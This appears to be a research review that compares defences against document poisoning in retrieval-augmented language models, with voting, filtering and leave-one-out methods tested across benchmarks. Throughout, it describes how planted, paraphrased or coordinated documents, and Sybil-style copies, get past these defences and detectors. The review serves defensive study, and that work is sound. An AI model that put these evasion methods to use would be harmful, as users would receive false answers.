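In tests of RAGPart and RAGMask, three unrelated documents were chosen for each of 512 questions and altered using four kinds of attack. Without a defence, retrievers returned at least one altered document for 10% to 91% of Natural Questions queries, depending on the attack and the retriever. RAGPart reduced this to 8% or less in every case, and RAGMask to 9% or less.

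RAGPart and RAGMask also removed honest documents. Averaged over the four retrievers, the share of Natural Questions queries for which the search found at least one relevant document fell from 74% to 49% with RAGPart and to 61% with RAGMask. RAGPart's 25-point drop is about a third of the original 74%, though Pathmanathan and colleagues describe the loss as minimal.

The strictness of RAGMask's test controls this trade-off. In one set of trials on FiQA, a strict threshold reduced the rate at which altered documents got through from 95% to 7%, but it also reduced the rate for relevant documents from 74% to 66%. A looser threshold kept the rate for relevant documents at 74% but let altered ones through for 49% of questions.

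A consensus defence works only if u exceeds k′, so removing one planted document doesn't help if a useful honest one is removed with it. The results record only whether at least one document of each kind got through, so they don't show the net effect on u − k′.

RAGPart's mathematical argument is also weaker against several planted documents than against one. A group of three fragments counts as corrupted if at least two of them contain the attacker's words. If two of a document's five fragments contain them, three of its ten possible groups are corrupted, or 30%. The argument holds only if this share is below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of planted documents. That limit is 50% for one planted document, 33% for two and 25% for three, so a 30% share is too high once there are three.

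Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that nothing at the retrieval stage can stop a document that is on topic but false, because the retriever measures what a text is about and not whether it is true. This is the most important limit of their defences, RAGPart and RAGMask. A document that says Mount Everest is in Spain, for example, already matches a question about where Everest is, so it contains no added words to dilute or delete. The coordinated passages in the CoordGuard study are of this kind. The two defences can therefore keep out unrelated documents that an attacker has forced into the results, but plausible false claims still reach the vote.

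### What to count in a real system

The dispute depends on how k′ and u are distributed across the questions that attackers target in real deployments. Both must be measured on the same searches, because three planted documents would lose a vote against six useful honest ones but win against two. Averages are also not enough, because an average of one planted document per question could mean one for every question, which a vote can usually handle, or five for every fifth question, which it cannot.

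Most searches would retrieve no planted documents. When Li and colleagues put planted passages for many questions into one collection, passages written for one question came near the top results for another only about 3% to 5% of the time. A survey of ordinary searches would therefore make almost any system look safe. A useful survey would need to sample questions that someone has a reason to attack, including obscure ones.

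The operator of a private collection could directly measure how often poisoned documents become the majority. Testers with ordinary accounts would add marked false documents to a copy of the collection, through the same channels and review as real contributors. For each question, the operator would count how many of these documents reached the top k, and people who knew the subject would count the useful honest documents among the same results. On the open web, where planting false pages would mislead real readers, researchers could take false claims that someone is already promoting and count the search results that support and dispute each one.

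A consensus defence would be a reasonable choice for a system if useful documents outnumbered planted ones (u > k′) for nearly all of the targeted questions. When Li and colleagues placed planted documents in the collection, they matched or outnumbered the useful ones for at least a fifth of the questions, and no method of counting votes would protect those questions.

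## How protection changes as the poisoned share grows

The attack success rate against a defended system depends on the attack as well as the defence. If an attacker succeeds on 50% of questions against a voting system, voting may have stopped almost no attacks, or it may have reduced the rate from 90%. The defence's protection is the success rate without it minus the rate with it, measured on the same questions.

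A single figure for protection can hide changes in both directions, so *Prevented is Not Protected* tracks each question separately. It counts the attacks that a defence prevents and the false answers that appear only when the defence is on. In one test on 100 HotpotQA questions, with one planted passage among five, a version of RobustRAG's keyword voting prevented 15 false answers but introduced 15 others, so its net protection was zero.

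### The cost when nothing is planted

When none of the retrieved documents are poisoned (k′ = 0), a defence has nothing to protect against but can still lower accuracy. In the CoordGuard study by Li and colleagues, the consensus rules lowered clean accuracy from 32.8% to 21.6%, which removed about two-thirds of the benefit of retrieval.

Shen found much smaller losses, of less than one point on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, probably because the set-ups differ. Li and colleagues retrieved five passages instead of ten, which left fewer honest answers to agree with one another. Their version of ReliabilityRAG also returned the most common short answer, whereas Shen's passes the chosen documents to the model in full. The 11-point loss is therefore a poor measure of Shen's design, though it is a fair measure of plain voting over five passages.

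The measured attack success rate is above zero even at k′ = 0. In the CoordGuard study, the undefended system gave the attacker's answer to 6.4% of questions before anything was planted, because attackers choose plausible wrong answers and a small model gives some of them on its own. The rate was still 6.8% when the researchers deleted exactly the planted passages, using knowledge that no real defender has, so about 7% is the best a defence can do in this study.

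### One, two and three planted passages out of five

The same study gives the most detailed results by number of planted passages. The table shows attack success rates at k = 5.

| Planted (k′) | Poisoned share | Undefended | Consensus rules | CoordGuard, always filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 48.4% | 22.8% | 21.3% |
| 2 | 40% | 54.3% | 51.9% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 60% | 57.8% | 59.1% | 8.1% |

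The consensus rules gave about 26 points of protection against one planted passage, 2 points against two, and none against three.

Those differences are approximate because the columns come from different samples. Li and colleagues tested the undefended system and CoordGuard in a controlled experiment, with 510 to 530 questions in each of four runs. They kept the question and the honest evidence fixed and changed only the number of planted passages. For the consensus rules, they sorted the questions from their main experiment by how many planted passages reached the top five. Questions with three planted passages in the top five may differ in other ways from questions with one, such as having weaker honest evidence.

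A rough check suggests the mismatch is modest. The published averages imply that about 16% of the exposed questions in the main experiment had one planted passage, 28% had two and 56% had three. Applying the controlled rates to that mix gives an undefended attack success rate of 55%, close to the 57.6% the researchers measured. This supports the overall comparison, but the two samples could still differ at a particular k′.

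Both consensus rules amounted to the same plain vote in this test, so the column counts as one result. The people who ran the test were also proposing a rival defence, which is another reason for caution. Still, the jump between one and two planted passages is what the honest-majority assumption predicts. With two planted passages among five, all three honest ones must be useful for the right answer to win.

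The pattern also holds across settings. Each row of the next table compares defended and undefended systems under the same attack, with three planted passages per question.

| Setting | Exposed questions with a planted majority | Undefended | Voting | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 5, passages added after the keyword search | 56% | 57.6% | 51.2% | 6 points |
| k = 5, passages placed in the collection | 26% | 51.3% | 41.7% | 10 points |
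| k = 20, passages added after the keyword search | 0% | 51.7% | 20.5% | 31 points |

Undefended attack success varies by only six points between these settings, while protection rises fivefold as planted documents stop forming majorities. The last row comes from a single run. The result at k = 5 was similar with Qwen3.5-9B, a newer and slightly larger model, where voting reduced attack success from 52.8% to 47.7%.

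Blocking the attacker's answer did not make the system more accurate. In the main experiment, the consensus rules answered 14.9% of attacked questions correctly, compared with 15.8% for the undefended system and 15.5% for the model without documents. With the passages in the collection, the system answered 17.5% correctly with voting and 21.1% without it. Voting therefore replaced some of the attacker's answers with other wrong answers and lost a few correct ones.

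### One planted document is often enough

The undefended system already fails often at k′ = 1, so a vote can help a lot there. *Prevented is Not Protected* reports how often the attacker's answer appeared in the replies of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to 100 HotpotQA questions.

| Planted | Retrieved (k) | Poisoned share | Replies containing the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0% | 17 |
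| 1 | 10 | 10% | 59 |
| 1 | 5 | 20% | 60 |
| 5 | 10 | 50% | 78 |
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 96 |

The first planted passage added about 43 replies, and four more together added 36 at k = 5. Doubling the number of retrieved documents hardly reduced the effect of a single planted passage. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, was no safer, with 57 such replies when one of five passages was planted and 95 when all five were.

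The researchers then tested whether the planted passages had to work together by keeping one at a time and rerunning the model. For all 96 HotpotQA replies and 91 of 92 Natural Questions replies, at least one of the five planted passages was enough on its own. Attacks that plant a single document, such as those in *DenialRAG*, exploit this weakness. When five are planted, the other four are mostly redundant against an undefended system, but each one counts against a defence that uses a vote.

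The study also tried instructing the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, but this was no substitute for voting. With one planted passage, replies that endorsed the attacker's answer rose from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions, as judged by a second language model.

Voting can also stop a rarer kind of attack, in which a planted passage misleads the model only when combined with an honest one. A voting system reads each document separately, so the model never sees the two passages together. The researchers built 311 such cases from HotpotQA. The undefended model gave the attacker's answer in 27, of which only seven actually depended on both passages. Keyword voting stopped six of those seven but introduced 11 false answers elsewhere, so the total fell only from 27 to 25.

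### Where counting should fail

A simple model explains why protection disappears well before half of the documents are poisoned. Let f be the fraction of honest documents that are useful. Of the k retrieved documents, k − k′ are honest, so the number of useful honest ones is

u = f(k − k′).

If every planted document supports the same false answer and the remaining honest ones abstain, counting fails when k′ reaches u. Solving k′ = f(k − k′) gives the poisoned share at which this happens:

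k′/k = f/(1 + f).

If every unpoisoned document is useful (f = 1), the limit is half of the retrieved documents. If only 60% are useful (f = 0.6), the limit is 3.75 out of ten (k = 10). Three planted documents should then lose to an average of 4.2 useful ones, while four should win against an average of 3.6. With f = 0.3, the limit falls to 2.3 out of ten.

Because f is an average, the defence fails on some questions before the limit and still works on others beyond it. The table shows the chance that useful documents outnumber planted ones when k = 10, assuming that each honest document has the same chance f of being useful, independently of the others.

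| Planted (k′) | f = 1 | f = 0.6 | f = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | over 99% | 80% |
| 2 | 100% | 95% | 45% |
| 3 | 100% | 71% | 13% |
| 4 | 100% | 23% | 1% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Real collections will produce a flatter curve than this, because some questions have many more useful documents than others. A single planted document defeats the defence on some questions, while on others the defence holds against four. The model also leaves out wrong answers from unpoisoned documents, which help the attacker whenever they match the false answer.

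The share of Shen's Google results that contained the correct answer word for word is a rough estimate of f. It was 26% for RealtimeQA, 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA, which would put the limits at 21%, 24% and 16% poisoned. The true limits are somewhat higher, because a page can give the answer in other words.

Protection also depends on the format of the question. Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on the multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA with ten documents. Certified accuracy was 71% with one malicious document, above 50% with three, and zero with five. To certify an answer against three, the leading option must be ahead by at least four votes among the seven remaining honest documents. So for more than half of the questions, at least four of the seven highest-ranked pages led the model to the correct option. That fraction is far larger than 26%, although both studies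 used the same 100 RealtimeQA questions. A model that sees four options can often pick the right one from a page that never states the answer outright, whereas the same page would lead it to abstain in free-text answering.

Some of the robustness at high poisoned shares comes from the model's memory. RobustRAG's decoding method falls back on that memory when the documents do not clearly agree, and does so more often at a higher η. Xiang and colleagues found that a higher η sometimes improved the guarantee against several malicious documents on Natural Questions, but not on RealtimeQA. Without retrieval, Mistral-7B answers far more questions from Natural Questions than from RealtimeQA. For biographies, the proof cannot fail as long as k′ is no larger than η, because the system can always fall back on text generated from the model's memory. The guarantee then holds under a large attack partly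 because the system ignores the documents, including the honest ones.

### Tests with up to 40% of the documents planted

Shen tested larger attacks under conditions that favour the defender. Shen replaced every page that lacked the answer with a rephrased page that had it, which in effect set f to 1. The attacker then planted instructions in the lowest-ranked documents.

When four of the ten documents were planted and the model was Mistral-7B, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of RealtimeQA questions correctly and RobustRAG about 26%. Six useful documents should outvote four planted ones, so RobustRAG's keyword filter is a likely cause of its fall. At the default thresholds, two planted documents are enough to put the attacker's answer on the final list beside the correct one.

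ReliabilityRAG avoids the problem because it keeps only the largest consistent group of documents. Its margin for error still shrinks as k′ grows. With six honest documents and four planted ones that agree with each other, the two groups tie if false alarms in the contradiction test remove just two documents from the honest group.

With 50 documents, Shen planted up to 20 (40%), all at the bottom of the list. ReliabilityRAG's accuracy on Natural Questions declined gradually, while RobustRAG's fell much faster. But under the default weights of ReliabilityRAG's sampling version, the last 20 documents carry about 3.7% of the total weight, so on average only one or two of the 20 sampled pairs would include a planted document. The same 20 documents at the top of the list would carry 88%. If the test used those weights, it shows that the defence can largely ignore documents at the bottom of the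 list, but gives little evidence of how it would handle an attacker with 40% of the total weight.

Defences that compare groups of documents reach their limit at a smaller poisoned share than those that compare single documents. PRA-RAG, by Tan and colleagues, needs most groups of three to contain no poisoned documents. If a share s of a large set of documents is poisoned, the chance that a random group of three is clean is about (1 − s)³, which falls below one half when s exceeds 21%. For groups of five, the limit is 13%. These limits apply even if every honest document is useful. RAGSentinel, by Quan and colleagues, has no such early cut-off, although its bound also loosens with each planted document.

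### Keyword voting on two benchmarks

One set of results seems to contradict this account when protection is measured by the endorsement of false answers. *Prevented is Not Protected* tested keyword voting, adapted from RobustRAG's published code, with Llama-3-8B and five retrieved passages. On Natural Questions, the defence helped more against one planted passage than against five, as expected. On HotpotQA, it barely helped against one but helped much more against five.

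The judge, GPT-4o-mini, marked between 9 and 25 replies out of 100 as "uncertain" in these conditions. The table therefore gives three counts of the same replies, each without and then with the defence.

| Benchmark | Planted | Attacker's answer appears | Judge: endorsed | Judge: endorsed or uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 60 → 60 | 35 → 34 | 44 → 47 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 96 → 91 | 77 → 58 | 87 → 75 |
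| Natural Questions | 1 | 64 → 42 | 42 → 20 | 53 → 33 |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 92 → 82 | 59 → 47 | 84 → 60 |

With one planted passage, voting prevented 20 to 22 false answers on Natural Questions and none or almost none on HotpotQA, however the uncertain replies are counted. With five, the counting matters much more, and protection ranges from 10 to 24 points on Natural Questions and from 5 to 19 on HotpotQA. The defence therefore helped more against five planted passages than against one on HotpotQA, and if the uncertain replies count as endorsements, it also helped slightly more on Natural Questions.

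The useful fraction f can explain the failure against one planted passage on HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions need facts from more than one article, so a system that reads each passage alone will seldom find the answer in any of them. With the planted passage among the five, only 21 of the 100 contexts still had all the passages that the benchmark lists as supporting the answer, 57 had some, and 22 had none. When few or none of the honest passages can yield a right answer alone, u may be zero, and the planted passage's answer is then the only vote.

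The filter's threshold may have made this worse. If the adapted version kept RobustRAG's default settings, a keyword needed support from a fifth of the isolated answers. With five passages (k = 5), that is at most one answer, so every planted word would have reached the final list. The improvement on Natural Questions would then have come from the last step, in which the model picks the right answer from a list that also contains the planted one.

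The HotpotQA results with five planted passages don't test honest-majority voting, because all five retrieved passages were planted in every case. An honest majority therefore can't explain the drop in endorsements from 77 to 58. The attacker's answer still appeared in 91 of the replies, so much of the change was in how the model presented it. The last step gives the model a list of keywords without any supporting text, which may make it less assertive or more likely to rely on its memory.

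Such counts are sensitive to how much of each reply is saved. An early version of the researchers' program saved only the first line of each reply from keyword voting, and the attacker's answer appeared in 23 HotpotQA replies with one planted passage and 26 with five. When the researchers corrected the error and used the full replies, the counts were 60 and 91.

Li and colleagues also found that voting did not help on HotpotQA. With three planted passages per question, attack success was 75.1% with RobustRAG and 73.5% without it, in a single run. In two studies with different models and different versions of the defence, then, voting over five separate passages gave little protection on questions that need several sources.

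### Filters do better against larger groups

CoordGuard, which deletes the closest group of relevant documents, shows nearly the reverse pattern, with protection growing as more passages are planted. In the controlled test by Li and colleagues, always filtering cut attack success by 27 percentage points with one planted passage, 48 with two and 50 with three. The systems with and without the filter answered the same questions, so their results can be compared directly. With two and three planted passages, attack success fell to 6.7% and 8.1%, about as low as if the filter had deleted exactly the planted passages.

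Li and colleagues explain the weaker result at k′ = 1 by noting that a single planted passage has no other to group with. This explanation is incomplete, since attack success still fell from 48.4% to 21.3%. The filter must often have deleted the planted passage together with honest ones on the same subject, and losing that good evidence may be why it did no better than voting at k′ = 1.

The filter weakens again when planted passages can fill the whole context. At k = 5, Li and colleagues varied how many passages the attacker supplied for each question.

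| Passages supplied | Undefended | CoordGuard, always filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6% | 16.5% |
| 3 | 54.3% | 17.9% |
| 5 | 55.7% | 38.3% |

When the attacker supplies five documents, deleting the closest group can leave only planted passages. The effect was similar when the attacker supplied three documents and the system retrieved only three, with attack success at 29.2%. So this kind of filter works best when the attacker has enough documents to form a group but too few to crowd out everything else.

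GuardRAG, by Jiao and colleagues, has a more abrupt weakness when few documents are poisoned, because it leaves alone any group of fewer than three documents. This rule spares pairs of honest documents, but it also lets through single-document attacks like those in *DenialRAG*.

In *Prevented is Not Protected*, TrustRAG's protection also grew with the number of planted passages. By the judge's verdicts, it reduced endorsements on HotpotQA from 35 to 11 with one planted passage and from 77 to 9 with five. On Natural Questions, it reduced them from 42 to 7 with one and from 59 to 2 with five. A filter that finds groups should improve as planted passages are added. But the five-passage HotpotQA contexts contained no honest passages, so much of the reduction there must have come from the model relying on its memory or refusing to commit to an answer.

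Simple string matching gave very different results for TrustRAG. With one planted passage on HotpotQA, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 replies both with and without the defence, because TrustRAG appeared to prevent 20 cases and introduce 20 others. When the researchers read all 40, they confirmed 16 of the preventions but only 6 of the introductions. In the other 14 apparent introductions, the model had mentioned the false answer in order to question or reject it.

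TrustRAG's replies are long, and the judge could not tell whether 147 of its 200 HotpotQA replies were correct even with no poisoned documents. The low endorsement counts therefore do not show how often users would have received a correct answer.

Some detectors that do not count votes also catch fewer attacks as the poisoned share grows. The same study tested two that examine the retriever's scores. A planted passage written to match the question tends to score well above the honest ones, so the detectors make the system abstain when the scores show an unusual gap or spread. With one planted passage on HotpotQA, each caught 59 of 60 replies containing the attacker's answer, at a false-alarm rate set to 1%. With five planted passages, they caught none of 96, because every passage had a similarly high score. On Natural Questions, the two caught 32 and 36 of 64 replies with one planted passage,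 and one of 92 with five.

### Combining a vote with a filter

Voting is strongest against a lone planted document and filters are strongest against a group, so combining them might cover both cases. Xiang and colleagues similarly recommend removing malicious documents at the retrieval stage, before RobustRAG votes. Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of defence but did not test them in sequence. Among the systems tested here, TrustRAG comes closest to combining them, since it deletes a tight group of documents and then looks for consistent information in the rest. But it also uses the model's own knowledge, so its results do not show how much a filter adds to a vote.

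Filtering documents before a vote is difficult because the filter would often delete the group that the vote would follow. Suppose a system retrieves ten documents for the mountain question. The table compares a vote on all ten with a vote after a filter has removed one whole group.

| Planted for Fuji | Useful for Everest | Irrelevant | Vote alone | After deleting the Fuji group | After deleting the Everest group |
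|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | Everest, 6 to 1 | no group to delete | Fuji, 1 to 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | Everest, 4 to 3 | Everest, 4 to 0 | Fuji, 3 to 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | Fuji, 5 to 3 | Everest, 3 to 0 | Fuji, 5 to 0 |

The filter corrects the vote in the last case if it picks the right group. In the first case it can only do harm, because a single planted page forms no group. The filter is then likely to delete the honest pages and make the vote fail when it would easily have succeeded. Filtering helps a vote only when it removes more planted documents than useful honest ones, and always filtering doesn't guarantee that when k′ is small or zero.

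An operator could instead let the vote choose the answer and refuse to give it whenever the filter flags an attack. At one of CoordGuard's thresholded settings, this system would refuse about one clean question in ten and block roughly half of the attacks, including some in which the planted documents had won the vote. The refusals would add protection where voting gives none if the filter mainly flags cases where three planted passages reach the top five, but they would add very little if it mainly flags questions that the vote would have answered correctly anyway.

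Another option is to pair a retrieval-score detector with a group filter. The detector caught nearly every successful single-passage attack on HotpotQA, and the filter works best against two or three poisoned passages. The detector would still miss about half of the successful single-passage attacks on Natural Questions. An attacker who knew about the detector could also try to write a passage that scored no higher than the honest ones but still reached the top k.

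## Copies and paraphrases: when many documents are really one source

A voting defence counts documents, but several documents can come from one source. One attacker may have written all the planted pages, and a dozen honest newspapers may have printed the same agency report. Shared origins don't invalidate the proofs behind voting defences, because those proofs, unlike many arguments for majority rule, don't assume that voters decide independently. They do assume a limit on k′, the number of poisoned documents, which one author can easily exceed by writing many.

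### What a certificate already allows for

RobustRAG's certificate already covers the worst case, in which every planted document votes for the runner-up. If the vote margin is four, three planted documents cannot change the winner, whether they are copies of one text or were written independently.

The certificate doesn't require honest documents to be independent. The evaluator counts the answers the honest documents give, including those from pages that copied each other.

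The weak point is the premise that k′ is small, because one person with a language model can write twenty pages on the same subject in minutes and post them under twenty names. An operator who expects one or two attackers might set k′ to one or two, which would be reasonable if each planted page required a separate break-in.

Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, described the problem in peer-to-peer networks, where computers work together without a central operator. These networks often use redundancy to guard against faulty or hostile members, but one hostile member with many identities can control a large part of the network and defeat that protection. A trusted agency could certify identities. Douceur showed that without a central authority of some kind, these attacks are always possible except under extreme and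 unrealistic assumptions about the members' resources and coordination.

Voting over retrieved documents relies on the same kind of redundancy, but an attacker gets one vote for each planted document the retriever returns.

### Honest pages that copy each other

Copying is also common among honest sources. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched a random sample of 200,000 English news articles for near-duplicates and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and so left out many articles' near-copies. Most groups of copies spanned two outlets, but 835 of the 12,243 groups spanned more than five.

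The researchers labelled 150 of the matched pairs by cause, with help from an AI assistant. News-agency stories accounted for 52 pairs, articles shared between publications with the same owner for 40, and syndicated material for 22. Another 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages.

Copying harms a vote when the original is wrong. Suppose the system retrieves six honest pages for the mountain question. Three independent pages support Everest, while the other three are newspaper reprints of an agency story that wrongly names K2. The honest pages are tied, so a single planted page naming K2 gives the wrong answer a majority.

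Copying also makes a wrong majority more likely, even when the average page remains as accurate. Suppose each of five honest pages has a 20% chance of giving the same wrong answer. If their errors are independent, most of the pages will be wrong about 6% of the time. If all five copy one source, they will all be wrong together 20% of the time. The average number of wrong pages is one in both cases, so an operator who measured only single-page accuracy would miss the difference.

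Copies of a correct page help the correct answer win the vote. Five reprints of one accurate page give Everest a margin of five, enough to withstand four planted pages. The reprints strengthen the certificate as much as five independent pages would, although they add no evidence that the original was right.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for how much evidence correlated sources provide. If n sources make numerical estimates, and their errors are normally distributed with the same variance and a correlation of ρ, the sources are worth

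n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. When ρ = 1, any number of sources is worth one. When ρ = 0.5, five sources are worth about 1.7 and twenty about 1.9, and no number is worth more than two. The formula describes accidental errors, so it cannot replace a limit on k′. An attacker chooses both how many pages to write and what they claim.

### Counting sources instead of documents

One remedy is to merge copies before the vote, so that each source has one vote. Suppose four copies of one false page support Fuji and three independent honest pages support Everest. If every document gets a vote, Fuji wins by four to three. If the system merges the copies first, Everest wins by three to one. But if the attacker rewords the copies enough that the system doesn't merge them, Fuji wins by four to three again. The table adds two variations.

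| Pages for Fuji | Pages for Everest | Vote by document | Vote after merging detected copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 identical | 3 independent | Fuji, 4 to 3 | Everest, 3 to 1 |
| 2 identical, 2 reworded | 3 independent | Fuji, 4 to 3 | tie, 3 to 3 |
| 4 reworded | 3 independent | Fuji, 4 to 3 | Fuji, 4 to 3 |
| 2 reworded | 3 identical | Everest, 3 to 2 | Fuji, 2 to 1 |

In the last case, merging makes the right answer lose a vote it would have won. This could easily happen in practice, because an honest website has no reason to disguise a reprint and an attacker does. Metales and colleagues edited 200 articles the way newspapers edit agency copy, removing the credit and first line and cutting the last 30%. Their near-duplicate detector still linked 92% of them to the originals. When three language models rewrote the same articles but kept the facts, the detector linked none of the 600 rewrites.

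Merging also discards evidence when documents share a source without being exact copies. Shao and colleagues simulated sources that each issue three reports, each right 65% of the time. If the reports' errors are independent, three agreeing reports from one source should count as three votes. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the reports should count as 1.7 votes, at 0.6 as about 1.3, and at 1 as one. A rule of one vote per source always counts them as one. Errors by two reporters at the same newspaper who interview different witnesses would be partly correlated, so merging by owner would discard some of the honest side's legitimate votes.

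### A benchmark of paraphrased groups

*A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) tests how well rewording hides a group of planted passages. For each question, a language model wrote six passages that supported the same false answer in different words. On 500 questions, the researchers compared these groups with groups of six nearly identical passages.

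They first tried to detect the groups. A word-overlap filter divides the number of distinct words that two passages share by the number that appear in either. An embedding filter compares the passages' vectors, which can stay close even when the wording changes.

| Filter | Threshold | Near-identical groups caught | Paraphrased groups caught | False alarms on honest same-topic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
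| Word overlap | 0.60 | 100% | 0% | not reported |
| Embedding similarity | 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Embedding similarity | 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Embedding similarity | 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Paraphrasing defeated the word-overlap filter completely. Lee and Kim emphasise that no embedding threshold separates paraphrased groups from honest pages as cleanly, but the embedding filter still caught 85.8% of those groups with 1.8% false alarms, which is a good result for a defender. The passages only had to differ in wording, though, so an attacker who also checked them against the embedding filter might evade it more often.

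The false-alarm rate applies to each pair of passages, and five honest pages on the same topic form ten pairs. If false alarms were independent, about one in six such sets would contain at least one false alarm at the 0.95 threshold, and almost three in four would at 0.90. Detecting a planted group also doesn't guarantee that all its pages will count as one vote. If only two of six planted pages were similar enough to merge, the group would still have five votes.

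The researchers then gave each set of six planted passages to Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, together with two passages that supported the right answer and two fillers.

| Reply | Near-identical passages | Paraphrased passages |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| Attacker's answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| No answer | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Some other answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

The attacker's answer was more than five times as common with paraphrases as with near-identical copies. But right answers stayed below 20% in both conditions, whereas the same model answered 44% to 47% of the full benchmark's questions correctly when nothing was planted. Near-identical copies therefore greatly reduced accuracy even though they rarely produced the attacker's answer. Strict scoring may account for some of the "other answer" category, because it required an exact match with an accepted answer.

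This experiment tested ordinary readers, which receive all the documents in one prompt. Nobody has yet tested a consensus defence on this benchmark. With six planted passages against two useful ones, a plain vote should fail however the passages are worded. Wording would matter if the system merged copies before voting, because near-identical planted passages could count as one vote against two, while paraphrased ones might still count as six.

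The mix of documents was also fixed in advance. When Lee and Kim let two retrieval systems choose the top ten from a pool that included the six planted passages, the systems selected about four of the six on average. Four planted passages can still outnumber the useful ones, but honest passages would more often be in the majority.

Varied wording doesn't always help the attacker. Metales and colleagues asked models whether claims about invented people were true, so the models had no prior knowledge to use. Llama 3.2, a small open model, accepted 6% of the false claims after one report, 71% after three identical reports from different outlets and 34% after three reports in different words. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger commercial model, accepted 64%, 76% and 100% under the same three conditions. Unlike in the Lee and Kim benchmark, nothing in these prompts contradicted the false claims, so the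 two studies are not directly comparable. But both show that an ordinary reader model may give extra weight to repeated reports without any evidence that they are independent.

### Deduplication and diversity reranking

Li and colleagues tested two standard ways to reduce repetition in their CoordGuard study. Cosine deduplication drops a passage if its vector is almost the same as that of a passage already kept. Diversity reranking, also known as maximal marginal relevance, selects passages one at a time and gives each candidate the score

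λ × (similarity to the question) − (1 − λ) × (similarity to the closest passage already selected),

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between relevance and variety.

Deduplication and reranking did little against three planted passages that supported the same answer in different words. Attack success was between 54.3% and 57.2% with these methods, compared with 57.6% for the undefended system. Clean accuracy stayed at 32.8% with deduplication and fell slightly, to 30.7%, with reranking.

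Deduplication would have had limited value here even if it had detected the copies, because it always keeps one, and one planted passage is often enough to mislead an undefended model. Removing the extra copies is more useful before a vote, where each would otherwise count separately.

Diversity reranking can select varied documents that are still one-sided, because documents on the same side can use different arguments and wording, as Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Factual Yet One-Sided*. One planted page might support Fuji with an invented survey and another with an invented expert, and the reranker may treat this difference as useful variety.

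Yang and colleagues propose a quota of two supporting documents, two opposing and one neutral. They designed it for controversial questions, where the injected documents are truthful but one-sided. A similar quota would work poorly for the mountain question, because it would give a false answer as much space as the true one.

Li and colleagues tested whether varied arguments could also hide a planted group from CoordGuard by writing passages that supported one false answer with different, incompatible evidence. Against the undefended system, attack success rose from 55.8% to 67.8%. With CoordGuard always filtering, attack success was 14.4%, about the same as the 15.1% for the standard attack. The filter still found a group to remove for 94.5% of questions.

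Simple paraphrasing didn't evade this filter either. In another test, attacks using paraphrased passages succeeded 12.0% of the time when the filter was always applied. Attacks using passages generated with less coordination succeeded 29.0% of the time against the defended system and 55.0% against the undefended one. An attacker can therefore gain something by making the passages less alike, but rewording alone seems to be of little use against a filter that groups documents by subject.

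GuardRAG, from Jiao and colleagues, uses deduplication only as a first step, to remove any document whose similarity to a higher-ranked one is at least 0.98. For 862 of the 900 attacked questions, its clustering put all the retrieved planted documents into one group. Group filters can therefore detect a paraphrased group that deduplication misses, but they also delete honest groups.

Merging reports by content may be a middle course. Metales and colleagues added a test that compares the people, places and organisations named in two reports, and showed a model only one report from each linked group. They tried this on 15,084 real news articles, some with lies inserted. Without merging, phi4, a 14-billion-parameter open model, accepted 57% to 67% of the lies. Merging reduced this to 9% for direct copies, 14% for rewrites and 34% for rewrites with invented details, which were harder to merge,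 but the model also accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims. The added test was much worse at recognising real articles that drew on the same source, and caught only 17% of them.

These experiments used a model that judged claims true or false, so they don't show how much merging would improve a vote. But they do suggest that a test for merging retrieved documents should compare content as well as wording.

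### Why removing one document at a time misses a coalition

Another way to find a planted document is to remove it and see whether the answer changes. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, describe a defence that first answers from all k documents, then answers again k times, leaving out a different document each time. It gives document i the score

A(i) = (1 − s(i)) + λ × max(0, ΔH(i)).

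Here s(i) is the similarity between the original answer and the answer without document i. ΔH(i) is how much the model's uncertainty falls without document i, and λ, set to 0.5, weights that fall. The system removes the document with the highest score and answers again.

This can work well against a lone planted page. Suppose the system retrieves one page that supports "Fuji" and four that support "Everest", and the model answers "Fuji". Without the Fuji page, the answer changes to "Everest", so that page gets a high score. Removing any one of the Everest pages does not change the answer.

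Now suppose there are two Fuji pages and three Everest pages, and either Fuji page is enough to mislead the model. When the system removes one Fuji page, the model still answers "Fuji" because of the other, so neither planted page stands out. Kumar and colleagues call the method structurally blind to such coalitions.

They state this weakness but have not measured it. Their main experiments placed at most one poisoned document among the five retrieved for each question. The defence reduced attack success to zero, but the undefended rate was only 3% to 10%, and each condition had 33 to 190 questions that the attack could have affected. The results are encouraging for single poisoned documents but are little evidence of how the defence handles several at once.

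Kumar and colleagues suggest repeating the process after each removal to break up a coalition one member at a time, but they have not reported results for it. The first round may fail if three planted pages each produce the same false answer, because removing any one leaves two and the system has no good basis for choosing a planted page. The method should work better if the false answer depends mainly on one planted page.

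The system could instead remove several documents at once. Testing every group of three among ten documents would require 120 extra answers, and a change in the answer still would not show whether the removed documents were honest or planted. If the model answers "Everest" because of three honest pages, removing them could change its answer to "Fuji", just as removing three planted pages could change it from "Fuji" to "Everest".

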